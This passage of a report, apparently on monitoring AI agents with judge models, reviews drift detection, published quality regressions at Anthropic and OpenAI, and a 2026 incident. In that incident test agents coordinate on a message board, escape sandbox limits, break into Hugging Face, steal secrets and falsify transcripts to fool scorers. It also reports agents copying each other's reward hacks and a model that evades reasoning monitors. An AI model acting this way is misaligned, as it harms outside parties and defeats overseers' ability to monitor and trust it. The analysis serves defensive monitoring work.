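A panel of judges is more useful for detecting a change in one of its members. If three judges have each flagged about 3% of the airline's runs for months and one suddenly flags 4%, that judge has probably changed or is having trouble with a new kind of request. If all three rise to 4%, the agents may have got worse, or all three judges may be making the same mistakes on new traffic. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged runs to find out.

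## Evidence from machine-learning services

Operators of machine-learning (ML) services had to distinguish a worse model from a change in traffic long before judge models existed. Banks, shops and advertisers have run ML models in live services for many years, mostly to sort cases into categories or predict a number. These models can start giving worse answers while every server runs normally, so operators have had to find other ways to detect the decline.

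Huyen (2022), in *Lecture 10. Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, gives the example of a translation service that should answer within a second and be right 99% of the time. If it is too slow, users usually see a timeout or an error page. If it is wrong too often, they may not notice, because people who need a translation often can't check it. Huyen also describes a company that bought a model to forecast how much of each grocery item it would need. The company was very happy with the model at first, but a year later it was throwing out expired stock and losing sales on items it had run out of. Staff corrected the forecasts by hand until the forecasts became too bad to use.

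### Labels that come too late

The direct way to check a live model is to compare its answers with what turned out to be true, which engineers call labels. Google Maps gets a label for its estimated arrival time as soon as the trip ends, and a shop can learn within minutes whether a customer clicked on a recommendation. Fraud labels take much longer, because customers can typically dispute a payment for one to three months and a bank can't presume that the payment was legitimate until that period ends. Huyen points out that a faulty fraud model could let through enough fraud in that time to bankrupt a small business.

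Operators can shorten the wait, but then some of their labels will be wrong. Huyen cites a study by Twitter's advertising team, which found that most clicks on an ad come within five minutes but some come hours later. A service that stops counting early therefore records some successes as failures. Similarly, if the airline checks its payment records an hour after each promised refund, it will count slow refunds as false successes, but if it waits three weeks for every payment to clear, it will learn about a faulty agent three weeks late.

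For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who had run models in production. One, who worked in finance, had no idea how well the models did on live data, because feedback took at least two weeks and sometimes never came. Another's company spent two to three years building a process for labelling live data by hand. Engineers who had worked on recommender systems didn't have this problem, because they could judge the models by whether users clicked.

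### Shifts in the inputs

Without labels, an operator can still check whether the inputs have changed. The usual tool is a two-sample test, which compares a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones and calculates how likely such a large difference would be if nothing had changed. For a single number, such as the length of a request, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

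*Z* = max over *z* of |*F*_old(*z*) − *F*_new(*z*)|,

where *F*(*z*) is the share of values at or below *z*. An operator who tests *K* features of the input at once can keep false alarms down by requiring a *p*-value below α/*K* instead of α.

A significant result means that the inputs have changed, but the model may be working as well as ever. Suppose baggage questions rise from 15% to 30% of the airline's 10,000 daily runs during the school holidays. That is a change of about 26 standard errors, so any reasonable test will detect it. The agent's overall failure rate is

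failure rate = sum over all kinds of request of (share of runs × failure rate on that kind).

If the agent fails 3% of baggage questions and 3% of everything else, its overall failure rate stays at 3% whatever the mix of questions. With enough traffic, even trivial changes become statistically significant. For an operator with a million runs a day, a rise from 15.0% to 15.2% is about four standard errors.

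An input test can also miss a real decline. If the airline changes its refund rules and nobody updates the agent's instructions, customers will ask the same questions as before and get outdated answers.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested many ways of detecting shifts in image data. They added noise to images, rotated them or removed some images from one category, then counted how often each method detected the change. The best method overall compared the image classifier's output probabilities instead of the raw pixels. With 20 new images, it detected large shifts in 54% of trials. It needed 10,000 images to detect small shifts as often.

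Some of the shifts they detected were harmless. In one test, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from angles between 0° and 175° and then gave it photographs from the other side. The method correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. They also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although the two sets are supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The *p*-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, but this shift was also harmless.

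Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a few labels to check whether a shift in inputs has hurt a model's accuracy. The operator trains a second model to tell new inputs from old ones, has people label the inputs that the second model rates most likely to be new, and measures the original model's accuracy on them. They found that this required labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the inputs in the sample. The airline could do the same by having staff read the few dozen runs that look least like last month's. This would show whether the agent copes with the new requests, but not whether it has got worse at the old ones.

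### What the engineers did in practice

Many of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed had set alerts on every input and output of their models, so something was nearly always out of range. One engineer said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and recalled only one in several years that had been worth getting up for at night. Others had silenced alerts because there were so many. The finance engineer found drift metrics useful mainly for explaining a drop in performance afterward.

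These engineers worried little about slow, natural drift because they retrained their models often, in some cases every day. An airline that rents its agent's model from an AI company can't do that. The engineers had more trouble with missing or corrupted data, which input checks are better suited to finding. According to Huyen, the technical chief of a monitoring company estimated that human errors cause 80% of the drifts its service detects. A drift alarm may therefore be a good reason to look for a bug, even if it provides little information about the model.

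Some bugs were almost undetectable without reading the code. One engineer described a large code change that swapped the correct answers in the training data. A colleague noticed the mistake while reviewing it. The bug would have lowered accuracy only slightly in production, and the engineer could think of no other way anyone would have found it. The same engineer said there was "no surefire strategy" for knowing when a model is doing worse than expected.

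Several companies limited the damage by releasing changes in stages, starting with a small share of traffic. Some first ran the new model in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions on live inputs but users never see the predictions. An airline could test a new agent the same way on copies of real requests, as long as the agent's tool calls had no real effect. But the copied conversation would stop making sense as soon as the new agent asked a question the old one hadn't.

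The interviews date from 2021 and 2022, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own networks, so the percentages are anecdotal. They are still good evidence that experienced operators, who had a choice of monitoring tools, had not found an alert that was both sensitive and usually right.

### Newer methods without labels

Researchers have since tried to build tests that respond only to harmful shifts. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) criticises ordinary input tests for being independent of how well the model performs, which can lead to needless retraining. It instead compares feature attributions, which are estimates of how much each input contributed to a prediction. This reduces the effect of changes in inputs that the model barely uses. The paper also develops a monitor for models that predict numbers.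 The monitor uses the uncertainty of each prediction, and the paper reports that it detects deterioration better than earlier methods.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, a method that looks for disagreement among models that fit the same training data equally well. If these models begin to disagree about live inputs, the training data no longer determines the answer, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong. Under certain assumptions, D3M rarely raises an alarm over a harmless shift in the data and reliably detects a harmful one. In tests on images and healthcare data, however, its detection rate varied between repeated runs, so an operator would have to tune it carefully.

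These methods were designed for models that output a category or a number. Two agents can word the same correct reply differently, so an operator would need a way to compare meanings before measuring disagreement between them. A judge model is a more direct substitute for late labels because it quickly gives each run it processes a label, though an imperfect one. But Li's 2026 monitor from the previous section still relies on 200 human-labelled anchors, so judge models have reduced the need for human labels but not removed it.

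### Ninety-six outages at Google

Many failures of ML services are not caused by the model. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) classified the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest ML pipelines, the software that prepares data, trains models and puts them into service. According to Huyen, 60 of the 96 failures examined (62.5%) had causes not directly related to ML. Most of the problems arose in coordinating many computers, such as scheduler errors, or in handling data, such as joining two sources incorrectly.

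*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by another Google engineer, gives slightly different figures for the same study. It classes 30% of the causes as inherent to ML and 40% as inherent to distributed systems, which spread work over many computers. Huyen's count leaves up to 37.5% for ML. The difference may be due to outages that involved ML but whose causes were not inherent to it.

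The study sorts outages by cause, not by how they were detected, so it doesn't show that ordinary metrics can catch 60 of every 96 failures. An ordinary cause can produce a decline in quality that those metrics miss. If a scheduler stops delivering new models, for example, the old one may go on answering at normal speed while its answers get staler. McGlohon writes that without safeguards, predictions get worse until users lose trust in the service, whereas with a quality dashboard the model's developer may notice before many users do.

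The study also includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it leaves out any slight declines that went undetected. Underwood (2021) says in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first detected in public.

The Google study is mostly useful to an operator with a live judge after scores have fallen. The airline should then check its recent releases, routing and data before it blames the model. Three more recent episodes involved seven changes, and six of those changes left the model's weights the same.

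### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

By the summer of 2025, Underwood was head of reliability at Anthropic, where three overlapping faults were making Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains each of them.

On August 5, Anthropic's software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased the share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. As a result, some people got a string of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

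On August 25, the company introduced a wrong setting on its TPUs, Google-designed chips that run some of its models. This occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Someone who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and generated code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault came from a change made at almost the same time to how Claude picks its next token. Claude calculates a probability for each candidate and chooses at random among the likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely candidates, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results on TPUs. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this problem until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The fault depended on details such as which operations had run beforehand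 and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so passing a test once was weak evidence that the system was working correctly.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. In its status notice *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it identify and isolate the faults.

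Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline. They were noisy, and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also restricted when engineers could read conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A judge model that gave engineers only scores might have eased that problem, though Anthropic would still have had to let software read the conversations.

Nothing in the postmortem suggests that latency or error rates gave a warning. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Underwood said the company already had capacity and reliability problems during much of July and August. Those problems would have made a small additional change in either metric easy to overlook.

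A live quality score could have missed the routing fault too. Suppose 90% of answers were normally good, and a misrouted request was 20 percentage points more likely to get a bad one. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, the overall rate of good answers would have fallen by 0.16 points. By the earlier formula, detecting that drop takes about 550,000 scored answers in each period. With 16% misrouted, the rate would have fallen by 3.2 points, which takes about 1,600 to detect. If each trace had recorded which kind of server handled the request, comparing the two kinds would have taken only about 60 scored answers from each. The airline should therefore record the server, software version and settings behind each run, even if it doesn't yet know which will matter.

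Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4 and finished releasing the fix to all its platforms on September 18. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens and added a test for unexpected characters before each release. It promised more sensitive evaluations and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These continuous evaluations are closer to Google's end-to-end tests than to live scoring, because they use their own questions and don't need customers' conversations. They can catch misrouting only if some of those questions go to the wrong server.

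Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, disagreed that better evaluations were the right lesson. He was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. He has a point about at least the token-picking fault, because code can compare the result of a fast calculation with an exact one, so no judge model has to infer the error from a slightly worse essay.

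### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Seven months later, users again noticed a decline before Anthropic could explain it. The three changes to Claude Code described at the start of the report lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. They affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but, as in 2025, couldn't at first distinguish them from normal variation.

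Anthropic's tests of the first change, which lowered reasoning effort, had shown slightly less intelligence and much lower latency on most tasks. The company judged this a good tradeoff, but users disagreed. Anthropic added notices telling them they could raise the setting. Most kept the default, and the company reversed the change after more complaints. A live judge might have measured the loss of intelligence more precisely, but people would still have had to decide how much loss to accept in exchange for speed.

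The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour, but it contained a bug. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch it. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a test suite that runs each session straight through would never create one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

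The bug also caused the cache misses mentioned earlier, which Anthropic believes drained some users' allowances. One miss is normal after an idle hour, but InfoQ cites Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team as saying that, in an extreme case, a user returning to a session with 900,000 tokens would use up a significant part of their allowance with one message. The change was meant to reduce that usage.

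A chart of cache misses in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug, since it would have shown repeated misses instead of the one expected. Anthropic says it manages its cache carefully, but it does not say that this metric triggered an alert. The bug affected only resumed sessions, so a company-wide average may have moved too little to stand out. Even a clear chart would have shown engineers only a cost problem. They would have needed traces or user reports to learn that the agent was also forgetting why it had made its earlier choices.

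The third change added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which made it less likely to be a chance result from running many evaluations. The company reversed the change at once.

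The lower effort and the word limits would both have looked like improvements on a chart of speed or cost. An operator who relies on such charts can therefore be misled as well as left without a warning.

Fortune (2026) reported that by late April several users said they had cancelled subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic responded with plans to evaluate every change to the agent's instructions more broadly, release changes more gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers. It also had two models review the code that had introduced the caching bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 didn't. Catching a bug before release is better than detecting it afterward with a live score, but Anthropic already knew this code was faulty and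 doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code.

### OpenAI's update of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released a noticeably sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. An airline that trains its agent on a judge's scores runs the same risk, as described earlier, except that here the judges were users.

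Before the release, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compared ratings and usage from a small number of users who tried the new version with those from other users. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. They didn't explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the update because of the good test results, despite the expert testers' concerns.

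| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Some expert testers have doubts, while evaluations and A/B tests look good |
| April 24–25 | OpenAI releases the update |
| April 26–27 | Staff watch early usage, user feedback and internal signals |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behavior is unacceptable and changes the model's instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

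Willison (2025), in the blog post *2nd May 2025*, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. OpenAI also calls its decision wrong and says it will now block a release over behavior problems even when the metrics look good. That policy is reasonable for serious concerns, but one correct hunch doesn't show that hunches are reliable. OpenAI had released five major updates of GPT-4o in a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had doubts about versions that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about every version, their warning would have had little value.

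Latency and error rates don't reveal flattery, but user approval is a more troubling measure because flattery can raise it. People who tried the new version liked it, perhaps partly because of the behavior that OpenAI later judged harmful. A live judge might have done better if its rubric had covered whether the model endorsed bad ideas to please the user, but scoring how satisfied the user seemed would probably have failed in the same way as the A/B test.

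### Who noticed first

| Change | In use | First known sign | Resource metrics | Existing evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three infrastructure faults | August 5 to September 18, 2025 | User reports | No reported warning | Missed the decline |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | A small drop in tests before release, then user reports | Latency improved | Showed a loss that Anthropic accepted |
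| Caching bug | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | User reports | More cache misses | Missed it |
| Word limits | April 16 to 20, 2026 | A broader evaluation, during an investigation prompted by users | Less text by design | Missed it at first |
| GPT-4o update | April 24 to 29, 2025 | Expert testers' doubts | No reported warning | Looked good |

These episodes are strong evidence that a service can run normally while its answers get worse, but much weaker evidence about how often evaluations fail. When an evaluation catches a fault before release, users never see it and the company has little reason to publish a postmortem. Public postmortems will therefore mostly describe faults that the evaluations missed and users found, even if the evaluations catch 95% of all faults.

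User reports came early but took a long time to become useful as a warning. Users probably began complaining about the first routing errors within days, but Anthropic started investigating about three weeks later. Some of those early complaints may have had other causes, since the fault affected less than 1% of requests for one model. OpenAI recognised its problem within about three days, probably because one change reached nearly everyone at once and a single conversation could be enough to notice it. An airline might hear quickly about a new agent that fails the same way for every customer, but an intermittent fault could last for weeks.

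Live scoring would have fixed only some of the evaluations' weaknesses. Anthropic's tests probably didn't include sessions left idle for an hour, and they may rarely have reached the misconfigured servers. A judge scoring real traffic would encounter those cases as often as they happen. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and a live judge whose rubric also omitted it could have missed it too. Noise is a problem for both evaluations and live scoring, as the 550,000 scored answers in the routing example show.

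Most of these changes were quality regressions rather than misbehavior. Only the GPT-4o update clearly changed conduct in a way that its developer's guidelines discouraged, and that model was a chatbot giving bad advice, not an agent taking unauthorized actions. This limits how much the airline can learn from user reports, because a customer who has just been told that a refund is on its way sees no problem to report, unlike a programmer whose coding agent forgets what it was doing.

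None of the companies describes a judge model scoring the affected traffic at the time, so the episodes can't show whether one would have raised the alarm sooner. An operator that had kept its traces could find out by having a judge score conversations from before and after the change, without telling it their dates. The operator would then set separate alarms on the judge's scores, the cache misses and the number of complaints, tune each to one false alarm a month, and compare the dates on which they went off. Someone who didn't know what had gone wrong would have to write the rubric, because telling the judge to look for forgetfulness or flattery would give it a hint that nobody had at the time.

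## Whether scores change before misbehavior does harm

Comparing the dates of two alarms shows which came first, but both may have come too late to prevent harm. The claim that live scores are a leading indicator of misbehavior can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Warning | Example at the airline | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Work gets worse before any misbehavior | The agent muddles fare rules, and a week later it starts promising refunds it never issues | Scores and incidents over many weeks, including weeks when scores fell and nothing followed |
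| Minor misbehavior comes before serious misbehavior | The agent skips identity checks, and later copies customer records | The rate of serious misbehavior after minor cases, compared with the rate without them |
| A flag during the act comes before the harm | The judge flags the copying before any record leaves the company | The times of the flag, the response and the harm |

Serious incidents are rare, which makes it hard to test whether a fall in quality predicts misbehavior. Suppose an operator runs 40 separate agents for 50 weeks, or 2,000 agent-weeks, and 20 of those agent-weeks contain a serious incident. If scores fall in 100 agent-weeks, there would be about one incident by chance in the 100 agent-weeks that come right after. Even if a fall tripled the risk, the operator would expect only three incidents, and three or more would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

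Agents have also misbehaved without any fall in the quality of their work. Claude Opus 4.6 lied to customers while outperforming every earlier model on Vending-Bench, and a corrupt success by definition ends with the right result. A judge that scored only how well the task went would have detected no decline in either case.

Minor misbehavior has the opposite problem of being too common. Cao and colleagues found violations so often in successful customer-service runs that nearly every serious incident would follow one, as would nearly every day without an incident. An investigator who looks back from an incident will therefore almost always find an earlier violation. To show that violations predict incidents, the investigator also has to count the violations that no incident followed.

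A flag during the act is the simplest to check:

usable lead time = time of harm − time of alarm − time needed to respond.

Claude Code's check blocked an agent's command to kill processes across some 2,000 pods before the command ran, so a model that reads an agent's actions can catch misbehavior early enough to prevent harm. Testing whether it does so earlier than other monitors would require an incident that several of them could have caught.

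### The warnings around the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closest to answering this question, because OpenAI has published dates for each signal. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted. OpenAI found that agents in earlier training runs had begun leaving each other messages in Artifactory in May and had used it to reach the internet by May 26.

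The table counts from the early morning of July 11 (UTC), when a Hugging Face production server first gave up confidential data.

| Date in 2026 | Signal at OpenAI | What followed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Staff saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board | About 46 days before |
| June 27 | A security tool detected a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
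| July 5 | Monitoring detected that Artifactory was down | Staff rebuilt it, and tests resumed on July 7 | More than 5 days before |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI reports no alert | Agents broke into Hugging Face | – |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual identity activity | Staff began stopping the tests that day | 8 days after |

Security telemetry and an outage alarm therefore both gave warnings before the breach. The warnings were correct in the sense that misbehaving agents had caused them. The port sweep left two weeks to prevent the harm, by the definition of lead time used for the airline.

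But the warnings didn't lead to lasting containment. In June, responders had already worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. OpenAI doesn't say why the responders thought the test could continue. A port sweep may have looked unremarkable in a test that asks agents to hack.

In July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory and treated it as a software flaw. They took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the vulnerable paths. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, within about a day of the tests resuming. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, even though one team had seen the board in May and responders had described it in June. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident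 and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

The July 19 alert came far too late to prevent the harm to Hugging Face, but it came before a later harm to OpenAI. The alert fired at 12:03, and at 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's secrets, such as passwords and keys. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. An operator following OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would have had about two hours to spare before the agents read the secrets.

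### Detection at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the victim, had the same trouble turning signals into a response. The company explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security telemetry, and that correlating several signals exposed the attack. This monitor combines the two approaches, since a language model judges security records instead of an agent's trace. Hugging Face had no access to the traces because the agents belonged to another company.

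noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the company's later and fuller account. Several layers of security software produced signals during the attack, but nothing connected them or raised their severity in time. The agents' last action came on July 13, more than two days after the breach, when the security team cut their access. The correlation that Hugging Face credits must therefore have come late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend.

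SANS's *SEC536*, a course from a security training organisation, describes the early probing as weak signals that each fell below the threshold for escalation. Combining such signals can make them far more informative. Seven independent signals, each twice as likely during an attack as on a normal day, are together 2⁷ = 128 times as likely. But real signals are seldom independent. A large software release might set off all seven at once, and a monitor that multiplied their ratios would then raise a high-confidence false alarm.

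### A page that OpenAI says it would have sent

OpenAI did not run its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. It had used them mainly on its own staff's coding agents, as in the system Tarre describes, and on many of its largest training runs. The company says its present monitoring, if it had been running, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

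The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so a judge would not have had to infer their intent from a pattern of connections. One of them reasoned that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. The agents were also active for about three days between regaining internet access and the breach, so a judge would have had many chances to flag them.

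Still, OpenAI made this reconstruction when it already knew the outcome. It had used hindsight to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behavior before reviewing past runs with them. It doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the monitor that it says would have sent the page. Outside investigators didn't test the claim. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices, but their agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

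OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which is a serious omission for a hacking test because the judge has to separate attacks that the task calls for from attacks that it forbids. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym output as unsafe. Since the task is to write an exploit, they would presumably have flagged honest attempts too, and so wouldn't have helped anyone decide which runs to stop.

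The result also depends on which harm counts. On July 9, about 44 hours before the breach at Hugging Face, agents ran code in an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online. A page 25 hours before the Hugging Face breach would have come about 19 hours too late for that customer. OpenAI gives the lead time only as "more than a day", so the page might have come before both intrusions or between them.

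Even a timely alert would have helped only if responders had handled it better than they handled the June alert. On June 27 they had a correct explanation and two weeks to act, but the test continued. A judge model might have persuaded them to pause it by quoting an agent's admission that it was acting without permission. The reconstruction assumes either that this would have persuaded them or that the new pausing rule was already in force.

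OpenAI has compared the infrastructure alarms it had in July with the judge it has now. A fair comparison would also replay the July events with the infrastructure defenses the company is now adding, which are sensors on individual machines, tripwires and alarms for attempts to get around network restrictions. Those might also have alerted staff earlier. The dated record favors telemetry for detection, while the case for the judge rests on a replay that no one has published in enough detail to check.

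### Traces that agents had altered

The incident also showed that traces can be unreliable evidence. The agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and many tried to alter them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command differed from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small tests, and the steps agents took to set up the falsification were still visible. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two accounts seem to conflict, although OpenAI may have been describing training runs.

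Even an accurate transcript could mislead a judge. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of their reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The firewall records in the ROME case did not have this weakness.

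Reasoning monitors may also have become less useful since July. *astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, argues that they work much less well on OpenAI's newer Astra model than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning, and it has more control over the reasoning it does write. A judge that would have caught the July agents from their admissions might therefore miss a later model doing the same thing.

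### What earlier flags cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though this varies widely. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use progressively more computing. An airline that rents its model can't see that internal activity, so it would have to start with a judge model that reads text.

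The airline's costs depend mostly on how early it wants misbehavior flagged. At the prices used earlier, its agent's input would cost about $33,200 a day for 10,000 runs of 80 steps each. Judging each run once it finishes would add less than 3% to that, while judging after every step would more than double it.

### Smaller misbehavior before the attack

OpenAI has some evidence that milder misconduct increased weeks before July. After the incident, it used its monitors to review a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the attack. Agents probed systems outside their task more often over the part of the run that OpenAI charted. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing because it helped agents finish tasks whose intended tools were missing or broken.

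The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents should have kept to themselves, rose sharply. An operator who charted only the number of flagged runs, without rating their severity, would have seen no trend.

These trends are weaker evidence of early warning than they look. OpenAI re-examined this training run because its model had caused an incident, and it doesn't report whether probing also rose in runs whose models caused none. If probing rose in every run, a rise wouldn't help predict incidents. The trend also appeared during training, while the model was changing. An airline that uses a fixed model would be more likely to see a sudden jump when it switched versions than a slow rise over weeks.

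In the July transcripts, milder misconduct led to worse misconduct within days. An agent with an impossible task started the main message board on July 8 to ask for help, and more than 50 others joined within hours. Until July 11, the agents spent most of their joint effort on fooling the software that scored the test. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Roughly 700 of the about 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack.

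Those counts suggest that use of the board would have been a good warning sign. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a monitor that flagged only those using the board would have picked out a small fraction of them, and about 58% of the agents it flagged would have been participants in the attack. Some of those flags would have given no lead time, however, because agents that found the board on July 11 often joined the attack almost at once. The agents also persuaded each other to take part, so their 700 decisions are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones, and one event isn't enough to estimate how often cheating leads to something worse.

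An even simpler number pointed to where trouble would start. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI also found that agents that used more reasoning tokens were more likely to take part. So past failures and token counts were enough to identify the riskiest runs without a judge. This is some evidence that poor performance can precede misbehavior, at least when an agent keeps working on a task it can't complete by permitted means. For the airline, the equivalent might be a refund request that the agent has no permission to grant. The airline could send such runs to the judge more often, or give the agent an acceptable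 way to stop.

### How one agent's cheating spreads

Experiments can show whether early misconduct causes more misconduct, which a single incident can't. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code that merely satisfied the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the problem.

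Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code, marked accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this higher rate to a sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

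In a separate experiment, seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for related models or in other settings. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

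Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with nothing to show whether it had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of non-planted agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the first planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

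In a network of that size, the number of cheating agents rises from about 21 to about 57. An operator could have prevented much of this rise by stopping the spread after one round, but only with a monitor that reads most of the traffic. If the first detection took 25 bad runs, as in the earlier example of 5% sampling, the network would already be in its second round after the planted cheat, and dozens of agents would be cheating or about to cheat.

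Detecting a cheat also did little to stop cheating from spreading if later agents could still see the cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated themselves. A late correction, a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests testing whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

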